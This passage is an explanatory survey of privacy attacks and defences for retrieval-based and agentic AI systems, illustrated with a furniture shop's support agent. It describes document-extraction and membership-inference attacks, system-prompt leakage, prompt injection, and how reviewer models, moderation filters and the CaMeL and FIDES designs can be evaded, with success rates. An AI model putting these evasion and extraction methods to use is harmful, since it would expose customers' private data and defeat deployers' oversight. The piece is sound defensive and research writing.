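Other attacks order the model to copy out the passages it has received. Coşğun and colleagues built one that alters words in the stolen passages to produce new searches, each aimed at a part of the collection the attack has not yet reached. Across the five systems, with 1,000 documents each and at most 2,000 queries, it recovered 68.5% to 96.9% of the documents in roughly their original wording. They then had Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, examine every prompt and reply. It blocked 1.2% to 40.8% of the queries, but the attack still recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of the documents.

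Open demands for text are easier to recognise than ordinary questions. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, a model that screened incoming messages for an intent to extract text stopped most attacks of this kind, but not IKEA, whose questions resembled real ones. The strongest protection was a minimum similarity score, below which the software retrieves nothing. Many attacks use odd searches that match no document well, and a minimum of 0.3 blocked much of what they would have extracted. IKEA's questions mostly scored above that. A minimum of 0.5 or more stopped nearly everything, but the software then also missed many documents needed to answer legitimate questions.

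The most effective defence against copying in these studies is from Xie and colleagues, whose software inserts random marker strings into each retrieved passage. Ordinary answers don't need the markers, so if one appears in a reply, the model is probably copying, and the software stops the reply. An attacker might tell the model to leave the markers out, so the software runs the same message a second time with an added request to print them. If they don't appear, the customer's message is probably suppressing them.

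In one of their tests, on a medical collection, the markers cut the share of passages an attacker recovered from 97.4% to 1.6%. When attackers knew about the defence and tried to evade it, the software detected about 94% to 96% of attempts. Without the second run, it detected only 52% of one kind of attempt and 23% of another. The software wrongly stopped between 0.08% and 0.15% of honest questions, which would be 8 to 15 a day at the furniture shop. The defence nearly doubled the computing work. It does not protect single facts, and Xie and colleagues did not design it to stop attackers who ask narrow questions one at a time.

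The furniture shop needs none of these defences if its collection holds only its public web pages.

### Finding out whether a document is there

Sometimes the existence of a document is secret. Suppose a competitor has obtained a draft recall notice for one of the shop's beds and wants to know whether the shop really plans to use it. If the draft is in the agent's collection, he can find out without getting the agent to quote it. Researchers call this membership inference. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of such attacks, explains that they work because an agent answers questions about a document more accurately and confidently if it can retrieve that document.

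Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with 30 natural questions for less than $0.02 per document. Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, reduced the number to five. A language model reads the attacker's copy of the document and writes five questions about its specific contents. The attacker asks the agent these questions and splits each answer into single claims. A second model judges whether the document supports each claim. An answer earns one point if the document supports at least one of its claims, and loses one point if the agent says it doesn't know. The score is the average over the five questions. If four answers earn a point and the agent declines the fifth question, the score is (4 − 1) / 5, or 0.6. A high score suggests that the document is in the collection.

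The researchers tested the method on three collections with four models, using 1,000 documents that were in each collection and 1,000 that were not. The chance that a document from inside the collection scored higher than one from outside ranged from 0.757 to 0.991, where guessing would give 0.5. In the best case, the method identified about 91% of the documents that were present while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. When the researchers switched off retrieval and asked the same questions, the result fell to about 0.5, so the signal came from the collection.

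When Nguyen and colleagues added defences such as rewriting the questions, reordering the passages and adding noise to the answers, the result on one of the four models stayed at around 0.90. GPT-4 caught about 6% of the attack's questions when asked to spot them. A specialised detector caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88% of legitimate questions.

The attacker must already have a copy of the document, or something close to it, so the attack can't uncover unknown secrets. But a patient's record or a signed contract may already be in the wrong hands, and confirmation can do further harm. If a shop's agent reads only the shop's website, the answer to the attacker's question is already public.

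### When the answer is wrong

An agent that answers only from public documents can still make a mistake that the company has to pay for. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the ruling on the airline's chatbot, involved no leak. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the journey, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct rule.

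British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found that the airline had been negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning suggests that a link under an agent's answer may not protect the deployer.

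An agent that reads only approved documents can fail in the same way. The furniture shop may have promised sixty days for returns during a Christmas sale and left the leaflet in the collection after the sale ended. Or the software may have split the thirty-day rule and the exception for opened mattresses into separate passages, then retrieved only the rule. In both cases, everything the model read was true when the shop approved it. If the agent sent 10,000 replies a day and one of them led to an unjustified refund of $200, the shop would lose about $73,000 a year.

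Removing expired documents helps, as does keeping each rule in the same passage as its exceptions. The shop could also have the software insert a fixed, human-written paragraph for refund terms, so that the model never rephrases them. These measures don't require secrecy, and the limits on private data would not have helped Moffatt.

### Too strict to be useful?

The main drawback of the strict rule is that the agent cannot look up an order. If 4,000 of the shop's 10,000 daily questions concern a particular order, the agent cannot resolve those 4,000, and some of the customers who asked them will phone instead. A deployer who built the agent to reduce phone calls may conclude that he has paid a lot for little more than a search tool.

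The rule also excludes some of the best answers. The shop's repair tickets may show that a certain drawer sticks until the customer turns one screw, but the fix isn't on the public help page. Defenders of the strict rule would have an employee turn that advice into a help article without the customers' names. This takes time, but people who never talk to the agent can then find the advice too.

Some companies sell the collection itself. Ada Health, for example, offers a symptom assessment that, according to Nguyen and colleagues, draws on the company's own clinical knowledge base. Such a company cannot publish everything its agent reads without giving its product away. It has to accept some copying and try to slow it by limiting the number of questions per account and using defences such as the markers.

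The furniture shop has an easier choice, because it can keep the strict rule for strangers and give logged-in customers a second agent with the per-customer order lookup. The shop would have to run the two agents as separate programs with separate credentials, so that a stranger who took over the public agent could not use it to look up orders.

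## The case for checking every reply before it is sent

A per-customer order lookup is enough only when the answer is in that customer's own rows. If customer 4182 asks why his sofa is two hours late, the explanation may be in the van's route for the day, which lists eight customers' addresses and the time the driver reached each one. An agent without access to the route can only repeat the promised delivery time. Supporters of pre-send checks would let the agent read the route but have each reply checked before it is sent.

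They point out that an address is not secret in itself. The driver needs customer 4182's address and the customer may want to confirm it, but nobody else on the route should see it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this contextual integrity. Whether a disclosure is proper depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and what rules apply in that setting. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, give the example of an agent talking to an insurance agent about a claim. It may need to disclose the patient's policy details, but in the same conversation it should not disclose what the patient told his doctor. They write the rule as a function:

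ψ(a, ρ) = 1 if information of type a may go to a person in role ρ, and 0 if it may not

For the furniture shop, ψ(delivery address, the customer who lives there) is 1 and ψ(delivery address, any other customer) is 0.

The shop sets its database permissions before anyone asks a question. Once the agent has drafted a reply, the shop also knows what the customer asked and which facts the reply includes. The agent may have read eight addresses but included only one in the draft. A check at this point can catch a leak whatever caused it, whether an attack, a planted document or a mix-up between two orders.

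### No way around the check

A check is of little use if the agent can send a message without it. In *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, Cai, Huang and Hou (2026) put a small program called a wrapper around their agent's email tool. When the agent tries to send an email, the wrapper captures the recipients, subject and body and holds the message back. It releases only the exact text that has passed the check. If the agent then tries to send a different body, the wrapper checks that too, so the agent never decides whether its own draft needs checking.

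The same program can enforce rules that require no judgement about the text. Nylas, which sells email services for agents, advises deployers to send every message through one function that limits the number sent per hour. Its servers can also reject messages to forbidden recipients, including those in BCC. The furniture shop could require that emails about an order go only to the address on the customer's account.

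In a chat window, the shop has to wait for the finished reply before displaying any of it. Many chatbots show each word as the model writes it, so the customer could read a leaked address before the check began.

### A draft with two leaks

Suppose the agent drafts this reply to customer 4182:

> Your sofa will arrive today between 4 and 6 pm. HERON-2 shows it on the van, but the driver ran late at 14 Alder Road. He will bring it to 9 Mill Lane as planned.

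The check should leave 9 Mill Lane, where customer 4182 lives. It should remove 14 Alder Road, which is another customer's home address, and HERON-2, which is the name of the shop's warehouse system.

The simplest check searches for patterns. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so a program can tell card numbers from most order numbers. Many access keys start with a recognisable prefix. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) uses such rules to keep secrets out of the text an agent sends to its model's provider, and the same rules would work on replies to customers. The paper also describes a key that a simple scanner could miss because it was in the middle of a longer command instead of directly after its name and an equals sign. The sofa draft passes this check because it contains no card number or key.

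Next, the software compares the draft with a list of internal names, such as those of servers, databases and tools. This catches HERON-2, and also "Heron 2" if the software ignores capitalization, spaces and hyphens. It would miss a staff nickname for the system, or a new system the shop forgot to list. The software could also compare the draft with every address the agent's tools returned during the conversation, except the customer's own. That would catch 14 Alder Road, but not "the corner house on Alder Road".

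A deployer can also detect drafts that copy the agent's instructions by planting a marker string in the system prompt, as Xie and colleagues do in retrieved passages. After someone noticed that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack, the company put a marker in an internal Slack discussion of a working attack prompt so it could tell whether any agent had picked up the prompt. The sofa draft would contain no marker, because the model disclosed facts from a lookup and did not copy its instructions.

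### Comparing the draft with the system prompt

The model might copy part of its instructions without the marker. To detect this, software can look for sequences of words that the draft and the system prompt share. Let G(x) be the set of all sequences of n consecutive words in a text x. For a system prompt S and a reply R, the overlap is the number of sequences in both sets:

overlap(S, R) = |G(S) ∩ G(R)|

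*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tests a filter that sends an empty reply if the model's reply shares at least one 5-gram with the prompt. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that sends a fixed refusal if the reply contains the whole prompt or any passage from it longer than a chosen limit.

Suppose the shop's system prompt includes the sentence "Offer refunds only within thirty days of delivery". Its eight words contain four five-word sequences. If the agent tells a customer that he can get a refund "within thirty days of delivery", the overlap is one and the filter blocks a good answer. With n = 6, the answer passes, but so do slightly longer copied passages. A translation or paraphrase of the system prompt could pass with no overlap. The sofa draft also passes, unless HERON-2 appears in the prompt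 among the same words.

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, use probabilities in place of shared words. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Their software averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the reply:

M = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word given the system prompt and the question, p₂ is that of the second word given everything before it, and k is the number of words. The researchers first collect two sets of replies, one written with the system prompt and one without. If a new reply's average fits the first set better, they take this as evidence that it reveals something about the prompt. The deployer chooses how strong the evidence must be. This method can detect a leak that contains no copied phrase, but some commercial providers don't release all the probabilities it needs. More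 generally, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) points out that such defences need some combination of the reply, the protected text, the model's probabilities and control over how it writes.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier can recognise personal data that has no fixed format. OpenAI has released one called Privacy Filter, a small model that a company can run on its own computers. It labels each piece of text as ordinary or as belonging to one of eight categories, including private names, addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It uses the surrounding words, so it can treat a public figure's name differently from a private person's. Deployers can also train it on their own examples. OpenAI reports that this raised its F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, from 54% to 96% on one specialised task.

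In OpenAI's example, a business email, the filter masks the sender's phone number, the recipient's first name in the greeting, and the product launch date that was the point of the email. This does little harm in logs and training data, where OpenAI recommends using the filter, but it would spoil a reply to a customer. On the sofa draft, the filter would probably flag both addresses, because it has no information about who will read the message. HERON-2 fits none of the filter's eight categories.

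### A second model with the recipient's details

The check must consider the recipient to treat the two addresses differently. A deployer can have a second language model review the draft alongside a short description of what this recipient may learn. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), the reviewing model receives the task, the recipient, the purpose, the permitted scope, and the names of fields that are necessary, prohibited or in dispute, but not the secret values. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, has a model sort retrieved items into essential and sensitive based on the sender, the recipient and the task, and give a reason for each decision.

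For the sofa draft, the shop's software would tell the reviewer that the recipient is customer 4182 and that he is asking about a delivery. It would allow the reply to include his order's status, the arrival time and his own address, but not other customers' details or internal names. The reviewer could then flag HERON-2 and 14 Alder Road. Both addresses in the draft are delivery addresses, so the reviewer would also need the customer's address from his verified account to recognise that 9 Mill Lane is allowed. Labels showing where each address came from would distinguish the two without relying on a model's judgement.

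A second model adds cost and delay to each of the shop's 10,000 daily replies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check that reduces the cost. The company built the check to review its coding agent's actions, such as running a command. In the first stage, a model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model reasons through the decision before answering again.

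The second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. If the rates were the same for the shop's replies, the first stage alone would wrongly stop 850 a day, while the full check would wrongly stop 40. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly blocked. On a set of only 52 actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

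### Self-review and separate review

Having the agent review its own draft would be cheaper. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests instructions that require an agent to score each message on four points before sending it. Every detail must be necessary for the request and suitable for the recipient. The message may not include anything from a private file that the user did not mention, or any personal preferences or history unless the user asked for them. The agent revises the draft until it passes all four.

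An agent reviewing its own draft has the whole conversation and every tool result in its context, so it can see that 14 Alder Road came from the van's route and that the customer lives somewhere else. But anything that misled the agent when it wrote the draft is still there during the review. If a customer persuades the agent that he manages the warehouse, it is likely to judge HERON-2 suitable for him both when it writes the reply and when it checks it.

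Deployers have relied on similar instructions to protect system prompts, with poor results. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications and extracted system prompts from more than 80% of them. About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions against doing so. The researchers could not read the prompts of the applications that did not leak, so the 52% figure does not measure how much such instructions help.

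A separate model can make the same mistake if it reads the same conversation. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, simulated an assistant's agent that received both shareable and private facts about one person, while another person's agent tried to obtain them. A guard model read the whole conversation and allowed or blocked each outgoing message. The researchers found from its reasoning that it sometimes allowed a leak because the private facts had reached the assistant without being blocked, which it treated as a sign that sharing them was acceptable.

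Anthropic therefore shows the reviewer of its coding agent's actions only the user's messages and the bare commands, not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent from arguing for a bad command and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. The reviewer sees the user's messages because the user of a coding tool is the person entitled to give instructions. A public agent's user may be the attacker, so the furniture shop would also withhold the customer's message and give the reviewer only the draft and the shop software's description of the recipient.

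This makes the reviewer harder to manipulate, but it will stop some good replies. Anthropic tried a version that saw only commands. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested. Suppose customer 4182 writes that his sister at 14 Alder Road will take the sofa if he is out. A reply confirming her address would be correct, but a reviewer that has not read his message would see only a stranger's address. Anthropic also acknowledges that its reviewer can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it.

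Even when the message is withheld from the reviewer, an attacker who controls the agent can have it write a sentence in the draft that is meant to influence the reviewer. But he has to do this without seeing the reviewer's instructions, and the pattern and name checks still apply because they do not follow instructions.

### Reading the model's activations

Das and Fioretto's NeuroFilter examines neither the customer's words nor the reply. While the agent's model processes a message, the software records its activations, the internal numbers it computes, at one chosen layer. It then calculates a score:

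score = a · w

Here a is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The researchers found the weights by training a simple classifier on messages that did and did not seek improper disclosures. If the score reaches a set limit, the software stops the model before it writes anything.

Some attackers spread a request over several harmless-looking messages. To detect this, the software measures how the activations change from one message to the next and adds up the movement in the suspicious direction. If three messages contribute 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5, the total of 0.8 exceeds a limit of 0.6, though no single message does. Das and Fioretto report that this takes about 0.06 milliseconds per message, compared with 2.8 seconds for a set of filters built from language models.

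NeuroFilter is an input filter, because it acts before a reply exists. It looks for bad intent, so it would probably not stop the draft to customer 4182, who asked an honest question about his sofa. The shop would also need access to the model's activations, which usually means hosting the model itself, and would have to train the filter for its own business. In the researchers' tests, the filter's weights for an insurance setting and a scheduling setting had almost nothing in common.

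### Redact, rewrite or block

Once the checks have examined the draft, the wrapper can do one of five things:

| Outcome | What customer 4182 receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The draft as written | He learns the system's name and another customer's address |
| Redact | The draft with HERON-2 and 14 Alder Road blacked out | He can see that the shop removed something |
| Rewrite | "The driver ran late at an earlier stop", with his own delivery details unchanged | The rewriting model may introduce an error |
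| Block | A general apology | He still doesn't know when the sofa will arrive |
| Send to a person | A corrected reply, after a wait | It takes up an employee's time |

Redaction is quick, but Xia and Park note that replacing a secret with a label such as "API key" reveals what kind of secret was there. An unlabelled gap reveals less, although the surrounding sentence may make the missing word obvious.

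Blocking everything suspicious makes an agent less useful. When Wen and colleagues trained their guard model on past leaks, it became much less helpful because it blocked messages without advising the agent how to fix them. They preferred a design in which a separate model reads each new piece of information and tells the agent what it may share before the agent writes a reply. In the sofa example, the model would advise the agent to mention the delay but not the other stop.

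Cai and colleagues' software rewrites the draft before checking it. The software first lists what the email must keep, what it should make less specific, what it must not add and what form it should take. A small model on the deployer's own computer edits the draft to follow this list, and a separate checker examines the result. If the checker finds a problem, the small model uses its comments to try again. After three failed rounds, the software blocks the email. The rule against additions matters because a model that removes an address may fill the gap with an invented reason for the delay.

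Having a small local model rewrite rejected drafts also limits how much an attacker can run up the bill. In the usual arrangement, the large model repairs its own rejected draft and rereads the conversation so far each time. Across 149 email tasks, attempts to extract private details increased the use of paid remote models by 32% in that arrangement, but by only 2% with local rewriting. These figures exclude the cost of running the small model.

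### When a refusal gives the answer

Blocking a reply can confirm the secret that the block was meant to protect. Suppose a shop's system prompt states that staff may refund up to $200 without a manager, and a filter blocks any reply containing that sentence. A customer asks the agent to repeat the sentence with $100, then with $150, then with $200. The filter allows the first two replies and blocks the third, so the customer learns that the limit is $200.

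Jiang and colleagues point out that to protect a secret, the deployer must make the final reply look the same whether or not the first draft leaked. When a system blocks harmful content, by contrast, a refusal usually reveals nothing. If their software detects a leak, it discards the draft and has the model answer the same message again with a dummy system prompt. The dummy has the same form and length as the real prompt but contains only general instructions. At the shop, the model would then repeat the $200 sentence as readily as the other two, so the customer would learn nothing from comparing the replies.

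The second answer cannot follow the shop's real rules, because the model no longer has them. It might, for example, offer a refund after forty days. It also takes longer to produce, which a patient attacker might notice. The shop could avoid both problems by leaving the refund limit out of the system prompt.

### Sending drafts to a person

Many deployers would have an employee decide the difficult cases. The best evidence on how well this works comes from coding tools, not customer service. Anthropic earlier found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

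To test people's attention to permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

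Anthropic published these results to justify making its automatic reviewer the default. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. An employee at the furniture shop would read ordinary sentences, which are easier to judge than computer commands. But the sofa draft would look fine to him too, unless his screen showed that 14 Alder Road belonged to someone else.

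People were more critical of larger decisions. Users of the coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, but only 3% of its requests to take a single step. The shop should therefore send its staff few drafts, with the doubtful words highlighted and the reason for doubt beside them. If each draft took three minutes to review, 40 a day would take two hours, while 850 would take more than 42 hours.

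The shop also has to decide which drafts to send. For deployers whose agents need to contact strangers, Nylas suggests human approval when an agent writes to a new domain. Anthropic's coding agent falls back to human approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The shop could apply a similar rule to conversations, since a customer whose questions lead to three blocked drafts in a row may be testing the filter.

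## The case for tracking where each piece of information came from

The draft to customer 4182 contained two street addresses. The agent's software had the source of each address when it looked them up, but did not keep it. Supporters of information-flow control want the software to label every value it reads, keep the labels when the agent combines values, and block messages to anyone the labels do not permit.

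Proponents of tracking argue that blanket isolation blocks too much information and that checking the final text comes too late. Suppose customer 4182 asks whether other buyers have had trouble with his sofa's legs. With row-level security, the agent can read only his own orders, so it cannot answer. With wider access, it might find customer 977's complaint and reply that another buyer's sofa gave way while he was recovering from a hip operation. The reply contains no name, address or number, so a pattern search would not flag it, and a second model without access to the complaint might not either. Anyone who knows customer 977 might still recognise him.

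Lahjouji and Colaco add that private data passes through an agent's database queries, tool calls and stored notes long before there is a reply to check. They advise a builder who can adopt only one advanced safeguard to choose information-flow control. It is the only safeguard in their survey that covers both facts pieced together from several sources and facts inferred over several conversations. They base this advice on their reading of the literature and did not test it.

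### Who may read it, and who could have written it

Each value needs two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the value. The trust label, which engineers call integrity, records whether an outsider could have written it. For example, a product review is public but untrusted, while the staff refund guide is trusted but private. Private data must not reach people without permission, and untrusted data must not influence actions that require trustworthy input. *SPA* (2026) traces these two rules to classic models of computer security.

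Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define what happens when an agent combines two values, x and y. Only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The sign ∩ means the people who are in both sets, so only people permitted to read both parts may read the combined result. The result is untrusted if either part is untrusted. The agent may send a message only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

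| Value | Who may read it | Could an outsider have written it? |
|---|---|---|
| Status of customer 4182's order | Customer 4182 and staff | No |
| Returns policy | Everyone | No |
| Customer 977's complaint | Customer 977 and staff | Yes |
| Reply based on the status and the policy | Customer 4182 and staff | No |
| Summary of the status and the complaint | Staff only | Yes |

The software can send the order status to customer 4182, with or without the returns policy. If a summary also uses the complaint, only staff can read it, because {4182, staff} ∩ {977, staff} = {staff}. The software would show it to an employee but would not send it to either customer, even if the wording looked harmless.

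### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not what the tools return. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the returned text but cannot call tools.

If customer 4182 asks for an email summarising the courier's notes on his delivery, the plan could look like this:

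```python
order = find_order(customer=4182)
notes = courier_notes(order)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(to=order.customer_email, body=summary)
```

The planning model writes all four lines before the software fetches the notes. If a note contains a planted command to email a stranger, the quarantined model may write a false or empty summary. But it has no email tool, and the plan includes only one email, to one address.

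The program that runs the plan, called an interpreter, also records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before it sends the email, it compares the recipient with the permitted readers of the summary. If the plan had mixed in customer 977's complaint, the interpreter would refuse to send the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary limits on an agent's environment. If those limits allow email at all, an attacker can get the agent to put private data into a plausible message.

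*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on five models. The researchers, one of whom had also worked on CaMeL, divided each of 97 ordinary office, banking, chat and travel tasks among several agents and planted hostile instructions in the data. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that attacks adapted to it might still succeed.

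In all the remaining failures, one agent had passed untrusted text to another inside an instruction, and the receiving agent's planner treated the text as part of its user's request. The furniture shop would run this risk if its public agent described a complaint in a message to a refund agent. When the researchers made the agents pass such text separately, where the receiving planner could not read it, no attack succeeded.

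CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the courier's note says that the sofa is back at the depot, an ordinary agent can look up the depot's next delivery, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that case.

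These tests measured only the effect of separating planning from reading, because the researchers set no rules about recipients. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the system's success rate on a set of banking tasks.

### How FIDES works

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) lets the planning model choose its next action after each lookup. It keeps one label for the whole context. When a lookup returns a value with a stricter label than the context's, FIDES stores the value in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

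Suppose the shop's agent looks up customer 4182's order. The model can read the status and the date, which come from the shop. The courier's note is free text from another company, so the model sees only a placeholder such as `#note_1`. It can still forward the note by writing the placeholder in an email, which the software replaces with the note's text when it sends the email.

If the planning model needs information from the note, it can send a question to an isolated model that has no tools and set the format of the answer in advance. For example, the question might be whether the courier found anyone at home, with only yes or no allowed as an answer. That answer is too short to contain a hostile instruction, so the shop may let the agent act on it. If the planning model reads the whole note instead, its context becomes untrusted.

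FIDES applies two rules before a tool call. An important action, such as a payment, requires a trusted context and trusted inputs. The agent may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. Without the two rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Twenty succeeded against a much simpler defence, in which the model first discards the tools it does not need. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or the ordinary agent, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

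The difference between them was in how many ordinary tasks they could still complete:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, success fell from about 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Some of this drop was intended, because several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Other failures came from the model confusing its variables. A better model, OpenAI's o1, made fewer of these mistakes and raised success on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so the drop may be smaller with current ones.

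### Leaks that the labels miss

A label follows data that the agent copies or summarises, but the agent can also reveal a secret through its actions. Suppose the shop's agent offers customer 4182 a voucher only if somebody else has complained about the same sofa. The offer contains no text from the complaint, but the customer can infer from it that there was one. Costa and colleagues deliberately do not try to prevent such leaks. To do so, FIDES would have to block nearly every outgoing action once the agent had read anything private.

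CaMeL tries to catch leaks of private data, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. A program can start with the public statement "this customer is rich" and change it to false if his balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, so the interpreter never marks the statement as private and the program can email it to anyone. They found another leak in the way CaMeL retries a blocked plan. Each refusal reveals one small fact about the private data, and an attacker who can trigger enough retries can work out all of it.

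Garby and colleagues responded with a programming language and proved that its tracking is correct, though the proof does not cover what an agent reveals by failing to finish. An agent they wrote in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with policy checks off.

### When the user is the attacker

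CaMeL and FIDES, as their designers describe them, assume an honest user. CaMeL builds its plan from the user's request, and FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted by default. At the furniture shop, a dishonest customer could ask for customer 977's complaint, and the planning model might write a program to fetch it. Only the rule about recipients would then protect the complaint. FIDES normally applies that rule to tool calls, not to replies to the user. Costa and colleagues note that a deployer can extend the rule to replies, and a public agent would need that extension.

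*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested dishonest requests in simulations where an outsider tried to get private facts about one person from an assistant's agent. In one attack, the outsider invited the agent to fill in its section of a shared document. In another, he asked it to tidy a list of true and invented facts so that only the true ones remained. In a third, he asked for a one-word reply by email while a shared page requested the details.

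The FlowSeal defence labels each private record with its owner, using information such as an email's sender or a document's access list. When the agent tries to write or share something, a program outside the model holds the request and checks the destination. It allows the request if the owner has approved the recipient and blocks it if the owner has blacklisted them. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the draft with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". A summary of two records needs permission for both.

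The researchers ran 105 scenarios three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. They compared FlowSeal with written instructions that made the agent verify identities and obtain consent before sharing anything:

| Attack | Private facts leaked with instructions | Private facts leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| List to tidy | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request split between email and page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

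Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 44.7% for agents given those instructions and 75.9% for agents with the most useful of the other defences. Shim and colleagues did not compare these rates with an unprotected agent's, so FlowSeal may reduce task completion by more than the 3.5-point gap between it and that defence. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack extracted 34.7% of the facts from agents whose defence relied on a model's advice, and none from agents with FlowSeal. They excluded prompt injection from their tests and did not test CaMeL or FIDES.

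Much of FlowSeal's usefulness depends on the model that compares drafts with records. When the researchers replaced the model's judgement with a constant "blocked", leaks in the shared-document attack stayed at 1.3%, but the agents completed no ordinary tasks. With a constant "safe", 24.9% of the facts leaked. In these scenarios, the record's owner had neither approved nor blacklisted the recipients, so the labels alone were not enough to identify a harmless message. The furniture shop would need the model less often, because customer 4182 has permission to read everything about his own order.

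FlowSeal was also too cautious when sharing was appropriate. In scenarios where the owner would consent if asked, its agents disclosed 32.7% of the requested facts, while agents with other defences disclosed between 61.0% and 85.6%. They asked for consent less often.

### Labels that spread to everything

Once the shop's agent has read customer 977's complaint, the strictest-label rule makes everything it writes afterwards private to staff, even a reply giving the opening hours. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without language models. They sent thousands of random tasks through networks of agents and counted the steps that took place under a sensitive label.

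Labels spread less when agents passed results directly to whoever needed them, and when only certain agents used the sensitive tools. Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the spread, but it could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs declassification, a way to remove labels.

The shop could have ordinary code count the complaints about a sofa's legs and give the agent the total once it exceeded twenty. Customer 4182 would get a useful answer, and nobody could trace it to customer 977. But every such exception needs care. FIDES can let yes-or-no answers through on the grounds that they reveal little, but Garby and colleagues object that an auditor cannot tell from a single run whether such an answer was harmless or a leak.

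Software can also try to work out which inputs influenced a result and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) found that this removed more unnecessary labels than most competing methods did, while keeping the labels on almost all the data behind successful attacks. A wrong guess by any such method can remove a label that mattered.

When the software blocks an action, *APPA* (2026) tells the agent how to continue. None of the 720 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of their tasks. With the protection left open, the agents completed at least 90% of their tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. On another set of tasks, one protected agent's success rate fell to 35.0% without the advice on how to continue.

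### Somebody has to write the labels

Labels and rules do not come with the software. AgentDojo had no labels, so Costa and colleagues had to add them. Peters-Gill and colleagues left out rules about recipients partly because any choice among the many possible rules would have been arbitrary. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because its planner must write code to handle results it has not seen.

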